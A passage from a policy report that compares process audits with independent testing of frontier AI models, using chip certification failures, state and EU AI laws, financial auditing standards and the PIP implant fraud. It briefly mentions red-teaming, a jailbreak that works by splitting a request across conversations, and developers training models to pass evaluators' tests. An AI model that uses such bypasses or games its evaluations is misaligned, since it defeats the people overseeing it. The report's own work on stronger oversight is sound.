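The second flaw affected a different kind of signature, ECDSA. *EUCLEAK* (Roche, 2024) showed that the time taken by one step of the calculation depended on a secret number, and that a probe held near the chip could pick up the variation. An attacker who opened the device and recorded it for a few minutes could later compute the key and make a clone. The equipment costs about €10,000. Roche demonstrated the attack on a YubiKey, a popular device for logging in to websites, and on a smart card. He suspects that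 it works on every Infineon security chip that uses the company's own cryptographic software.

By Roche's count, this software had gone through 77 evaluations and 27 smaller reviews of changes over 14 years. These evaluations used the two highest grades of vulnerability analysis, and the laboratories had access to the source code.

If the 77 evaluations had been independent and each had a 5% chance of finding the flaw, the chance of all of them missing it would have been about 2% (0.95⁷⁷). So either each evaluation was even less likely to find the flaw or the evaluations tended to miss the same things. They covered only 19 chip models and many were renewals, so they were not 77 fresh attempts. Janovsky and colleagues say that the laboratory that first evaluated a product usually re-evaluates it.

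These cases count against both ways of auditing. The laboratories had the design documents and the code, as a process auditor would, and they also attacked the chips. Outsiders found the flaws, and they could pursue one question for as long as they liked. Nemec and colleagues studied the statistics of large numbers of keys without taking a chip apart. Roche worked on his attack on and off for two years and gave it up at one point.

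But outsiders don't know how many flaws the laboratories did find, because their detailed results are confidential and the developer can fix a flaw before the certificate appears. Roche still saw a use for the laboratories. When Infineon offered him a chip with corrected software, he declined to test it and left that to the evaluation laboratory, which could read the source code. According to heise online's *EUCLEAK*, some products certified by BSI had to be recertified with updated software.

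### Four causes of the complaints

The chip flaws show that subtle faults are hard to find even with good access. Most complaints about paperwork have more ordinary causes, and each cause needs a different remedy.

**Documents written for the evaluator.** A developer had to produce the security target at the start of an evaluation. Higaki complained that the information for it often wasn't available until late in development, and wanted evaluations to fit developers' normal work. A document written only for the evaluator cannot have guided the people who built the product. The same would be true of a safety case that an AI developer wrote after deciding to release a model. The red team's original logs would be better evidence, because its members needed them for their own work.

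Sellers could choose their own security requirements if their product didn't follow a protection profile, and this made such products hard to compare. *A Quantitative Analysis of Common Criteria Certification Practice* (Kaluvuri, Bezzi and Roudier) analysed 1,876 security targets and found that only 14% of products, averaged across categories, followed a profile. Janovsky and colleagues give the example of a network camera whose evaluation treated its network connection as always trusted. The certification report stated that attackers had no chance of connecting a malicious device to the local network, so the laboratory probably never tested the most obvious way in.

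**A certificate covers only one version of a product.** When somebody finds a flaw in that version, the developer can either fix it and sell the new version without a certificate, or keep selling the flawed one. Common Criteria lets developers get small changes approved without a full evaluation, but Kaluvuri and colleagues found that only 22% of products were under this arrangement. Janovsky and colleagues read 25 of these updates, all for products in which vulnerabilities had been found. One contained instructions for users to keep a vulnerable feature switched off. Another, issued three years after the product was first certified, fixed three flaws that had been public before certification.

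Sellers pay the laboratories that evaluate their products, an arrangement that Janovsky and colleagues describe as a conflict of interest. Shapiro told Route Fifty that sellers were negotiating with evaluators and "walking down the street" to another laboratory if they did not get what they wanted. Paller said some foreign laboratories were making a fortune because they were easier to satisfy than American ones. None of these sources measured how much the arrangement changed the results, though researchers have run experiments on this in other industries.

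Solving one of these problems can leave the others unsolved. If a government had paid the laboratory that evaluated Windows 2000, the protection profile would still have been based on the assumption that nobody was hostile.

### What defenders said

Richard Smith, a computer scientist who had worked on evaluations at a security company, studied 860 evaluations from 1984 to 2005. According to Jackson's *The Common Criteria*, Smith believed that evaluations make products more secure, and that the question for a company is whether they are worth the money. He said a typical evaluation took two years and cost $250,000. Even after he allowed for mergers and business failures, 49% of the companies taking part since 2002 appeared to have dropped out, which suggests that many decided against evaluation. Smith concluded that the system "isn't good, but it's better than nothing".

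These figures measure companies' behavior rather than the security of their products, so the claim about security rests mainly on Smith's experience. But some of the critics partly agreed with that claim. Shapiro thought evaluation had some benefit but was not cost-effective, and Paller said he would have accepted it if it had cost $10,000 and taken a few weeks.

The 2004 blog post makes a better case for examining a developer's process. Evaluators visited the developer's site to check how it controlled versions and delivered the product. Without these controls, customers might install something different from what the laboratory had tested. An AAL-2 audit includes a similar check on AI models.

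### How governments changed the scheme

The National Information Assurance Partnership, the US government body in charge of Common Criteria, had itself warned buyers not to rely on EALs alone. It later stopped accepting evaluations based only on an EAL and began requiring products to meet an approved protection profile for their type. These profiles specify the threats and the tests that the laboratory must perform. For example, under the profile for network devices such as routers, the laboratory must run set tests and look for known weaknesses, but it does not have to review the developer's own tests.

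The US reform therefore moved away from process audits and towards independent testing. This made results easier to compare and stopped sellers from leaving out inconvenient functions. But evaluations became less thorough, because the laboratory sees little of the design and has no developer tests to learn from. The reform also made the quality of the profile more important, as Windows 2000 had already shown.

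In 2014 the member countries changed their agreement to recognise each other's certificates only up to EAL2, instead of EAL4, except for products that meet a "collaborative" protection profile, which governments and industry write together. Kaluvuri and colleagues welcomed the plan for such profiles because it would make products easier to compare. The United Kingdom stopped issuing certificates in 2019, although it still recognises those from other members.

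The European Union kept the deeper evaluations. Its EUCC scheme replaced the member states' own schemes in February 2025. Its two levels, "substantial" and "high", depend on how strong an attacker the laboratory has to imitate. Certificates normally last up to five years, during which the developer must watch for new vulnerabilities, analyse how they affect the product and report the results to the body that issued the certificate. This monitoring deals with part of the frozen-version problem, but developers still choose and pay the laboratory. The website sec-certs, which grew out of Janovsky and colleagues' study, lists an EUCC certificate from December 2025 for a family of Infineon security chips.

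## What current laws and codes require auditors to do

No American law yet requires anyone outside a frontier developer to test its models. Illinois will require a yearly outside audit from 2028, but the auditor will check whether the developer has followed the law and its own safety framework. The European Union comes closer to independent testing, through a voluntary code with two large exceptions. Other American states have so far regulated either what developers disclose or the auditors themselves.

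### Illinois's yearly audit

The Illinois Senate passed SB 315 by 52 votes to 5 and the House passed it by 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, by the lawyers Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, reports that the governor signed the bill on 6 July 2026 despite the Trump administration's strong opposition to state regulation of AI developers.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires "large frontier developers" to hire an auditor every year. These are companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had revenues above $500 million in the previous year. The requirement applies to each developer starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after the developer first qualifies, whichever is later.

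The auditor checks compliance with Section 10 of the Act, which requires the developer to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon or evading its developer's control. A risk counts as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. The framework must describe how the developer sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, applies safeguards, uses third parties to assess risks, and handles models it uses only internally. The developer must follow this framework and publish a summary of its risk assessments with each new model. The duties to report accidents and protect whistleblowers are in other sections, although Cooley, a law firm, describes the audit as covering the whole Act.

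The auditor may see all materials "reasonably necessary" for the work, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. The developer can require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises, and can forbid notes and copies. The Act does not mention access to the model. An auditor might argue that its job requires running the model, but it has no duty to run it, and the developer could refuse.

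The auditor's report must state whether the developer has "substantially complied", explain any material deviations, assess the company's internal controls in detail, and describe the audit's methods. Within 30 days of receiving it, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. It is unclear whether these officials can demand the full report, because one clause gives them access "with redactions" while another exempts any unredacted copy they hold from freedom of information requests.

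A developer that skips the audit or breaks its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. A $3 million penalty is at most 0.6% of yearly revenue for any company the audit requirement covers.

### Can compliance show that the tests work?

An audit against a developer's own framework can ensure rigorous testing only if the framework sets a demanding standard for it, which Illinois does not require. The developer only has to describe its approach to thresholds and safeguards, and an accurate description of a weak approach would meet that requirement.

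Suppose the invented developer promises in its framework that five red-teamers will attack each new model for two weeks, and that it will release the model only if fewer than 1 in 100 attempts succeed. The auditor reads the logs and staff records and confirms that the developer did all this. The red team never tried splitting a request across several conversations, but the framework didn't require this, so the auditor has no deviation to report. The only recommendations the Act calls for are on how the developer can better ensure compliance, and these need not include better tests.

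If the developer had promised in its framework to use a red team as capable as a well-funded criminal group, the auditor would have to judge whether five people working for two weeks were good enough, and the audit would be much more useful. But ambitious promises are easier to break than vague ones, and breaking one can lead to a fine, so the law gives developers a reason to promise little. The certificate for Windows 2000 had a similar weakness, but Microsoft at least used a standard profile, whereas an AI developer writes its own framework.

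One provision of Section 10 could require the auditor to do more, because it bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how the developer manages it. An auditor checking compliance with the section should therefore check whether the developer's published claims are true. If the developer claims that fewer than 1 in 100 attacks succeed, the most direct check is to attack the model.

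The Act excuses statements that were made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances, so an auditor could stop after finding that the developer had sensible grounds for its claim. But an auditor can hardly decide whether it was reasonable to rely on a test without examining the test. Illinois auditors could use this provision to justify reviewing a developer's test methods, though nobody will know how they interpret it until the first audits.

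Auditors will also have to work out what a proper audit is. The Act tells them to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but these mostly do not exist for frontier AI as they do for accounting. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) similarly objected that the audits and risk evaluations in a federal plan proposed by OpenAI relied on methods that did not yet exist. Illinois has allowed until 2028 to develop such methods.

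Timing also limits the audit. A developer may release several models in a year, and the Act does not require it to wait for the auditor before releasing any of them.

The audit should still catch a developer that skipped tests it had promised or released a model that failed them. Cooley warns its clients that audit reports could become "roadmaps for regulators" by exposing gaps between a company's written policies and its practice. That risk to developers is also a good reason for the public to want the audits.

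### Outside testing in the European Union

The EU's AI Act covers more models than the Illinois law. Its strictest duties for general-purpose AI apply to models with "systemic risk". The act presumes this risk in any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the Illinois threshold. Developers must evaluate these models and try to make them misbehave, but they don't have to bring in outsiders to do it.

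That requirement comes from the *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, which the European Commission published in July 2025. Developers can sign the code and use it to show that they comply with the act. Those that do not sign must show compliance another way. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed in 2025, but Meta refused.

Under Appendix 3.5 of the code's chapter on safety and security, a developer must have independent external evaluators test its model for each systemic risk, in addition to its own testing. The evaluators need expertise in the risk, experience of testing models, and adequate security for the information they receive. The developer must give them adequate access to the model, as well as adequate information, time and other resources. It may not store or analyse the inputs and outputs of their tests without their permission. Otherwise, it could train its next model to pass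 the tests.

A developer can do without external evaluators in two situations:

- The model is "similarly safe or safer", meaning roughly that it poses no more of the risk in question than a model that has already been through the full assessment.
- The developer has looked for qualified evaluators early enough, for example through a public call lasting 20 working days, and failed to appoint any. It must then take the extra uncertainty into account when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

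The exception for similar models is sensible for small updates, but the developer makes the comparison itself, largely from its own tests. If those tests missed a new danger, the developer could conclude from them that it needs no outside evaluator. The other exception lets a developer go ahead with a model that no outsider has tested, but only after a real search for qualified testers. This exception could matter a great deal while such testers are scarce.

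Developers have to justify these decisions to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose AI. They send it a report on each model, with any available reports from the external evaluators or an explanation of why there were none. Developers need to publish only summaries, and only as far as necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks.

Under Article 92 of the AI Act, the AI Office can also evaluate a model itself when the developer's information is not enough to judge compliance, or to investigate systemic risks, particularly after a warning from the EU's scientific panel. It can appoint independent experts and demand access to the model through an interface or other technical means, including source code. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose AI, and it can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover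 or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $10 billion in revenue, the maximum fine would be $300 million, which is 100 times Illinois's highest penalty for one violation.

These powers give a developer a reason to take outside testing seriously even if it has not signed the code. But the Office decides when to use them, so a model could reach the market without being tested under Article 92.

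According to Cooley, Vietnamese law requires high-risk AI systems to undergo audits and independent tests before deployment and after significant changes. The requirement depends on a system's risk class, so it does not apply specifically to frontier models.

### California, New York and Virginia

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), whose main duties began in January 2026, requires large developers to describe in a published framework how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. They must also disclose with each new model how far third-party evaluators were involved, but they can comply by stating that they used none. Illinois borrowed much of the bill's language. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also requires a published framework and risk assessments. The law firm Cooley confirms that neither the California law nor the New York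 law requires an independent audit.

In September 2026 California's governor signed two laws about auditors on the same day. The final text of the first, SB 813, directs a state agency to decide by 1 January 2028 how an auditor can qualify as an "independent verification organization", and expressly does not require any developer to hire one (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). A California State Senate press release described the law more broadly, crediting it with "establishing independent, third-party evaluations of artificial intelligence".

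Under SB 813, an applicant will have to show that it can assess the risks of an AI model, and submit the benchmarks and methods it proposes to use. These requirements go beyond checking compliance, and a qualified organisation might well test models. A developer has some incentive to hire one, because if somebody sues it for harm its model caused, having had an audit under a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. The organisation must report its methods to the state every year, but SB 813 does not require anyone to publish the results of an audit.

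The other law, AB 1405, covers process audits. The text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) defines a "covered AI audit" as one that assesses the internal controls, processes or systems a developer needs to comply with state law. From 1 January 2029, nobody may sell or conduct such an audit in California without joining a public register, which also collects complaints of misconduct. A laboratory that only measures how well a model can hack would probably not need to register, because it does not assess the developer's controls.

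AB 1405 requires the auditor's report to list anything within the audit's scope that the auditor did not assess, and any material gaps in the evidence or access it received. If the invented developer had refused to hand over some of its red team's logs, the report would have to mention this. But the auditor gives the report to the developer, and the law does not require either of them to publish it.

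Virginia is at an earlier stage. Its HB 797 directs a legislative commission to study licensing AI auditors and recommend a law, which legislators could consider in early 2027, according to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*.

Illinois and California have not coordinated their dates. Illinois's first mandatory audits could begin on the day California's criteria for verification organisations are due, a year before California has to open its register.

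### The White House accord

Six companies' pledges to hire auditors by the end of December 2026 come from a voluntary accord signed in September. The accord covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, as Mascellino reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026). According to Stan, the companies later agreed to announce a timetable for technical safety controls by 31 December and to put minimum internal standards for those controls in place by 31 January 2027.

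An auditor could therefore start work a month before the company has written the standards. The published commitment is only to "hire an external auditor". It does not specify methods or whether the auditor should examine the company's tests or run new ones, so a company could meet it with either kind of audit, even a minimal one.

### Bills in Congress

The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in the House in July 2026, addressed the problem of developers writing their own rules by dividing the work between two outside organisations. According to the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, an auditor would certify that a large developer complied with its published framework. For the very largest developers, a licensed verification organisation would also judge whether the framework was adequate to reduce catastrophic risk. In the invented example, the auditor would confirm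 that five red-teamers had worked for two weeks, and the verifier would decide whether that was enough.

*FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) gives a maximum penalty of $1 million per violation per day, so a month-long violation could cost ten times Illinois's maximum for a repeat offence. OpenAI endorsed the bill, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*.

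The bill leaves the choice of tests to the verifiers. Fathom, which supports the bill, argues that this lets competing organisations improve their methods as the science advances, while the government can revoke the licence of any that does poor work. Writing today's tests into law would be a mistake, but unless the licensing rules required more, a verifier could judge a framework adequate after only reading documents. If developers choose their verifiers, competition could also reward leniency, as critics said it did under Common Criteria.

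*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three serious proposals that existed by early December. All would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and has no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require government approval before each release, and also relies on independent verifiers. Only the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two Democrats and a Republican, would have the government itself test models before release or internal use, by placing government evaluators inside AI companies.

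Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three bills, but point out that most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months. Illinois's audits might begin before then, even if Congress passed the act immediately. None of the bills would override stronger state laws. Illinois also lets a developer follow a federal law instead of the state's, provided that the federal law requires equally strict outside audits of the developer's risk assessments.

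Anthropic has circulated a competing draft, which Politico published in October 2026. According to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (The Next Web, 2026), safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill then before Congress. Evaluators would not need a licence, and the government could block a model only by proving to a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The draft would also have overridden some state laws. Anthropic called this wording "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. The lack of licensing matters most for audits, because a developer could hire an evaluator whose competence no public body had checked.

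### Where each instrument falls

The table runs from instruments that require no outside check to those under which outsiders test the model.

| Instrument | Status or start | What outsiders must do | Must they test the model? | Place on the range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Since January 2026 | Nothing; the developer discloses any outside evaluation | No | Disclosure only |
| New York RAISE Act | January 2027 | Nothing | No | Disclosure only |
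| Virginia HB 797 | Enacted | Nothing yet; a commission studies licensing | No | Not yet on the range |
| California SB 813 | Criteria due by January 2028 | Assess AI risks, if a developer hires them | No, but they may | Either kind |
| White House accord | Auditors hired by 31 December 2026 | Not specified | Not specified | Either kind |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Under revision | Evaluate developers, without needing a licence | Unsettled | Unsettled |
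| California AB 1405 | January 2029 | Follow set rules when auditing internal controls | No | Process audit |
| Illinois SB 315 | January 2028 | Audit compliance with Section 10 and the developer's framework | No | Process audit |
| FRONTIER Act, July version | Proposed; since revised | Certify compliance and judge whether the framework is adequate | Left to the verifier | Process audit, perhaps with tests |
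| MONITOR Act | Proposed | Verify models before the government approves release | Left largely to the verifier | Between the two |
| EU AI Act, Article 92 | Since August 2026 | Nothing routinely; the AI Office may evaluate a model | Only if the Office decides to | Independent testing, at the Office's choice |
| EU Code of Practice | Applies to signatories | Evaluate the model for each systemic risk | Yes, with two exceptions | Independent testing |
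| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Government evaluators work inside the company | Yes, before release or internal use | Independent testing |

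## Deciding which claims can rest on the developer's tests

A developer makes many claims about a new model, and an auditor has time to retest only some of them. The laws and pledges on outside audits mostly leave that choice to the auditor. The auditor can choose by asking how bad an error would be, how close the result is to a threshold, whether an outsider could repeat the test, and whether the developer benefits from a particular result.

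### Sorting the claims

Whether a claim can rest on the developer's tests depends mostly on how much harm an error would cause. If a developer is wrong about how often its model refuses harmless requests, some customers will be annoyed, but if it is wrong about whether the model can help someone make a biological weapon, many people could die. When an error could be that harmful, the auditor should run at least some tests of its own, however good the developer's records look.

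The auditor can do less when a result is far below any threshold that matters. The Frontier Model Forum suggests that checking selected parts of the developer's work may be enough for a model well below a dangerous threshold, while a model near or above one may also need tests that use different methods.

Whether a result counts as near the limit depends on its uncertainty. The hypothetical developer's red team succeeded in 15 of 2,000 attempts, or 0.75%, which is below the claimed limit of 1%. If the true rate were exactly 1%, the team would still have had about a 15% chance of seeing 15 or fewer successes. Five successes would have been convincing, but 15 are too many to establish the claim, even if every attempt was fair.

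If an outsider can repeat a test, the auditor can rerun a sample of it, and a developer that expects this has less reason to make its results look better than they are. Other tests are hard to repeat because they need hundreds of volunteers or methods that the developer won't share. Few outsiders could have repeated OpenAI's gpt-oss experiments, for example. When the auditor has to rely on the developer's process to support a claim, it should examine that process more closely than usual.

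Finally, a developer can start selling a model it calls safe but may have to delay one it calls dangerous. OpenAI's finding that Astra had crossed its "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity delayed the model, so an auditor has little reason to suspect that OpenAI exaggerated. A developer could still have a reason to exaggerate, because hacking skill also appeals to customers who defend networks. But for safety, overstating a danger is usually less harmful than understating it.

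The table applies these questions to some invented claims.

| Claim | Harm if wrong | Distance from threshold | Can an outsider repeat it? | Does the developer gain? | What the auditor should do |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model refuses 3% of harmless requests | Low | No threshold | Yes | Yes | Rerun a small sample, or leave it |
| The model has crossed the threshold for cyberattacks | Low, since the error would be on the safe side | Just over | Yes | Probably not | Accept it and turn to the safeguards |
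| The model scores 20% on a virology test where 60% would cause concern | Severe | Far | Yes | Yes | Review the test, rerun a sample and try a few tests of its own |
| Fewer than 1 in 100 attempts to get prohibited help succeed | Severe | Close | Yes | Yes | Attack the model at length |
| In a trial, the model gave novices little help with laboratory work | Severe | Close | No | Yes | Study the methods and raw data, test related skills, and report what remains unverified |

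### How financial auditors decide

Financial auditors can't check every transaction of a large company, so they also have to decide how much to rely on their client. They can test the company's controls, its own checks against error and fraud, such as a rule that a second person must approve each payment. They can also test the figures directly, for example by asking a bank to confirm a balance. Testing controls corresponds to a process audit, and testing figures to independent testing.

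The international standard ISA 330 governs the choice. The UK's Financial Reporting Council (FRC) publishes a British version, and the FRC's *International Standard on Auditing (UK) 330 (Revised July 2017)* (2022) has several rules that would carry over to AI:

- An auditor that wants to rely on a control must test whether it works, and needs stronger evidence the more it relies on the control.
- Whatever the auditor thinks of the controls, it must directly test every material class of transactions, account balance and disclosure. An item is material if an error in it could affect the decisions of people who use the accounts.
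- Where the auditor has identified a significant risk, it must design direct tests for that risk. If it also relies on controls there, it must test them again in the current year. It can rely on other controls for longer if they haven't changed, but must retest them at least every third audit.
- If the auditor cannot get enough evidence, it must qualify its opinion or decline to give one.

The FRC gives two reasons for requiring auditors to test material items directly. The auditor's assessment of the risks is a judgement and may miss some, and managers can override controls. Both reasons apply to AI developers, because an auditor may not think of every way to misuse a model and an executive can overrule a red team.

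Under the same standard, a material error found by direct testing is a strong sign that the controls are deficient, but finding no errors is not evidence that the controls work. An AI auditor that attacks a model for a week without success therefore learns very little about the developer's red team, though it does learn something about the model. If the auditor quickly finds a flaw the developer did not list, it should doubt the red team's other results too.

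Many companies also employ internal auditors, whose work resembles the external auditor's. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board's *ISA 610 (Revised 2013), Using the Work of Internal Auditors* (2013) sets out when an external auditor may use this work. The external auditor may not use it if the internal auditors lack competence, a systematic approach or enough protection for their objectivity. Otherwise, the external auditor must do more of the work itself when the risk is higher or the work calls for more judgement. It must also redo some of the internal auditors' work, and it alone is responsible for the opinion.

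A developer's red team could serve as internal auditors, but only if it has some independence. If its head reports to the executive responsible for launching the model on time, the team would probably fail the objectivity test. Under ISA 610, the auditor would then have to treat the team's work as another control and test whether it is effective.

The IAASB proposes to drop the requirement that auditors directly test every material item regardless of risk, according to *Audit evidence & Risk response* (2026) from the New Zealand standard-setter XRB. The board wants auditors to rely on the more robust risk assessment that a newer standard requires. They would also have to document more of their reasoning and step back to evaluate the evidence as a whole. The IAASB is taking comments until 15 December 2026 (IAASB, 2026) and aims to issue final standards in late 2027, according to its work plan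 (IAASB, 2026).

AI auditors should keep the stricter rule for now. Financial auditors have long experience of how accounts go wrong, so it is reasonable to trust their judgement that an item carries no risk, but nobody has comparable experience of how frontier models go wrong.

### The audit risk model

Financial auditors also have a formula for how much direct testing to do:

**audit risk = inherent risk × control risk × detection risk**

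*AS 1101*, a standard from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates auditors in the United States, defines four kinds of risk. Audit risk is the risk that the auditor approves accounts that contain a material error. Inherent risk is how susceptible an item is to such an error before any controls. Control risk is the risk that the company's controls fail to prevent or catch the error in time. Detection risk is the risk that the auditor's own tests miss it too.

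The auditor chooses an acceptable audit risk, estimates inherent and control risk, and solves for detection risk. If the company's controls are better, the auditor can accept a larger detection risk and needs fewer direct tests. The PCAOB's *AS 2315* gives a slightly longer version of the formula for planning samples, and warns that it leaves out some relevant factors.

In the invented example, the auditor's concern is a serious flaw that isn't among the 40 on the developer's list. Suppose the auditor will accept a 5% risk of missing one and sets inherent risk at 100%, meaning it assumes the model had such a flaw before anyone tested it. Suppose also that internal testing misses 60% of flaws, a figure the auditor would have to estimate by experiment. The allowable detection risk is then 5% ÷ (100% × 60%), or 8.3%. If internal testing misses only 30%, the allowable detection risk is 16.7%.

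To work out how many tests this takes, suppose the flaw lets 1 in 100 random attempts through. The chance that *n* attempts all miss it is 0.99ⁿ, so the auditor needs enough attempts, with none getting through, to bring this chance down to the allowable detection risk.

| Share of flaws that internal testing misses | Allowable detection risk | Clean attempts needed |
|---|---|---|
| 100% (no reliance on the developer) | 5% | 299 |
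| 60% | 8.3% | 248 |
| 30% | 16.7% | 179 |
| 10% | 50% | 69 |
| 5% | 100% | 0 |

An attempt counts as clean if it fails, or if it succeeds only through one of the 40 known flaws. If those successes counted against the developer, a model with a true success rate of 0.75% would fail the 248-attempt test about 85% of the time, even though the developer's claim was correct.

Mediocre internal testing saves the auditor little work. A red team that finds 40% of flaws reduces the number of attempts from 299 to 248, about a sixth. The saving is large only when the developer's testing is very good, and an auditor needs a lot of evidence to conclude that it is. In the last row, the formula would let the auditor skip direct testing altogether, but ISA 330 currently forbids this for material items, and the 5% estimate might be wrong.

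### Where the arithmetic misleads

The formula treats each attack as a random draw, but real attackers look for weak points, learn from their failures and tell each other what works. A trick that only 1 in 100,000 random attempts would find could work every time for someone who has read about it online. The auditor could make 248 attempts, or even 10,000, without finding it.

The formula also assumes that the developer and the auditor miss flaws independently. In the example, the red team made 2,000 attempts. If those had been random draws from the same pool as the auditor's, the chance of missing a flaw that lets through 1 in 100 attempts would be about 2 in a billion (0.99²⁰⁰⁰). So if such a flaw is still there, the red team must have made the wrong kind of attempts to find it. For example, the flaw might appear only when a request is split across several conversations, which the red team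 didn't try. An auditor that makes the same kind of attempts as the red team will also miss it, whether it makes 248 or 2,000.

This can make the true risk much higher than the formula gives. Suppose internal testing misses 60% of flaws, and the auditor uses such similar methods that it misses 50% of those flaws instead of 8.3%. The chance that both miss a flaw is then 30% rather than 5%.

The PCAOB distinguishes sampling risk from nonsampling risk. Sampling risk is the risk that a sample differs from the whole, and a larger sample reduces it. Nonsampling risk covers everything else, including choosing a procedure that can't find the error. For example, asking customers to confirm the debts in a company's books will not reveal debts that the company left out. To look for missing sales, an auditor would have to start from another source, such as shipping documents. The formula assumes that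 nonsampling risk is negligible, which may be fair for a well-run audit of accounts, but it is probably the largest risk in an audit of a language model.

To check whether the list of 40 flaws is complete, an AI auditor likewise needs a source other than the red team's log, such as users' reports, jailbreaks shared online, or attacks by a team that has not seen the list.

Random sampling works for some claims, such as that the red team graded its attempts correctly. The auditor can draw a random sample of attempts from the log and grade them again. In the PCAOB's example, finding no errors in a sample of 60 items may be enough to conclude that the true error rate is below 5%. If the auditor finds two or more errors, it may have to conclude that the risk of a higher rate is unacceptable. Sampling works here because nobody is choosing the log entries to defeat the auditor, provided that the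 log is complete.

The formula is therefore useful for deciding how much effort each claim deserves, but not for certifying that the remaining risk is 5%.

### Regulating how a firm manages risk

Regulators in other industries have faced a similar choice between checking results and checking how a firm manages its risks. *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) distinguishes three approaches. A regulator can require a particular technology, require a particular result, or require each firm to study its own risks and plan how to control them. Coglianese and Lazer call the last approach management-based regulation.

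They argue that requiring a particular technology works best when firms are alike and change slowly, because one rule then suits them all. Requiring a particular result works best when the regulator can measure results cheaply. The case for management-based regulation is strongest when neither condition holds, because firms then know much more than the regulator about what would work.

Frontier AI fits that description fairly well. Models and safeguards change within months, and nobody can directly measure how likely a model is to contribute to a catastrophe. The theory therefore supports laws like Illinois's, which require a developer to write a safety framework and follow it.

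But the theory also predicts that firms will avoid unwelcome discoveries. Coglianese and Lazer imagine a firm with a 10% chance of finding a way to gain $1 million by studying its processes. The study is worth $100,000 on average, so the firm would do it if it cost less than that. Suppose there is also a 10% chance that the study will reveal a problem that the regulator would force the firm to spend $2 million on. The study would then lose the firm $100,000 on average, so the firm would rather not do it. If the firm has already done the study, it has a reason to hide what it found. An AI developer that must delay a model after finding a dangerous capability is in the same position.

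When firms gain nothing from studying a risk or from acting on what they learn, the regulator has to enforce both. Coglianese and Lazer think this is probably the most common situation. The regulator then needs access to the firm's data and the skill to judge whether the firm's plan fits that data.

American meat safety shows how hard this decision is. Inspectors used to check carcasses by sight and smell, which does not reveal bacteria. Since 1996, the Department of Agriculture has required meat and poultry plants to identify the points where contamination could occur, set a limit for each and monitor it. A government report in 2002 found that inspectors typically lacked the expertise to evaluate these plans. The department also tests samples of meat for *Salmonella* and *E. coli*, but this testing could not replace the plans, because the samples cover little of the meat and some of it ships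 before the results arrive.

Evidence on what management-based regulation achieves is limited. Massachusetts requires firms that use toxic chemicals to plan how to use less, but not to carry out the plan. According to Coglianese and Lazer, about 80% of the facilities in one survey reported carrying out at least some of the projects they had identified. This voluntary action is encouraging, but it is self-reported, and the figure doesn't show how much pollution fell or what the facilities would have done without the law. Coglianese and Nash conclude in *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance* that such strategies can yield positive results, but probably not results large or reliable enough to make them the mainstay of environmental protection.

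Proposals for AI security follow a similar pattern. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) outlines three schemes for making developers protect their systems from theft and misuse. The two voluntary schemes rely on incident reports, regular scans for vulnerabilities, and periodic audits by an outside assessor. Only the strictest scheme, meant to withstand attacks by foreign states, has the government try to break into the developer's systems.

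### The PIP breast implants

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) sold breast implants to hundreds of thousands of women. European law required an outside body to certify high-risk medical devices, and PIP hired TÜV Rheinland, a German certification company. TÜV examined the implants' design documents and audited PIP's quality system, the procedures meant to ensure that every implant matched the approved design.

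TÜV inspected PIP's premises eight times between 1998 and 2008, always with advance notice, and found nothing wrong. But for years PIP had been filling most of its implants with a cheaper gel made from industrial silicone and unapproved for medical use. The company's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, later told police that he had ordered staff to hide this from TÜV. French government inspectors discovered the fraud in 2010 after reports that the implants were rupturing unusually often, and a French court sentenced Mas to four years in prison in 2013.

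During those ten years, TÜV never inspected PIP's business records or had the implants examined. Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient who had her implants removed, sued TÜV for €40,000. She argued that PIP's invoices and delivery notes would have shown that the company was not using the approved silicone.

In February 2017 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that certifiers had no general duty to make unannounced inspections, examine devices or check business records. They did have to take all necessary steps once they had evidence that a device might not meet the requirements. But a certifier that inspects only what the maker prepares for it is unlikely to find such evidence.

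The EU closed much of the gap by changing the rules. In 2013 the European Commission recommended that certifiers carry out unannounced audits at least once every three years and test sample devices. The Medical Device Regulation, adopted in 2017 and applied from 2021, requires unannounced audits at least once every five years. During these audits, the certifier must normally test a sample of the devices, or a sample from the production process, against the approved design.

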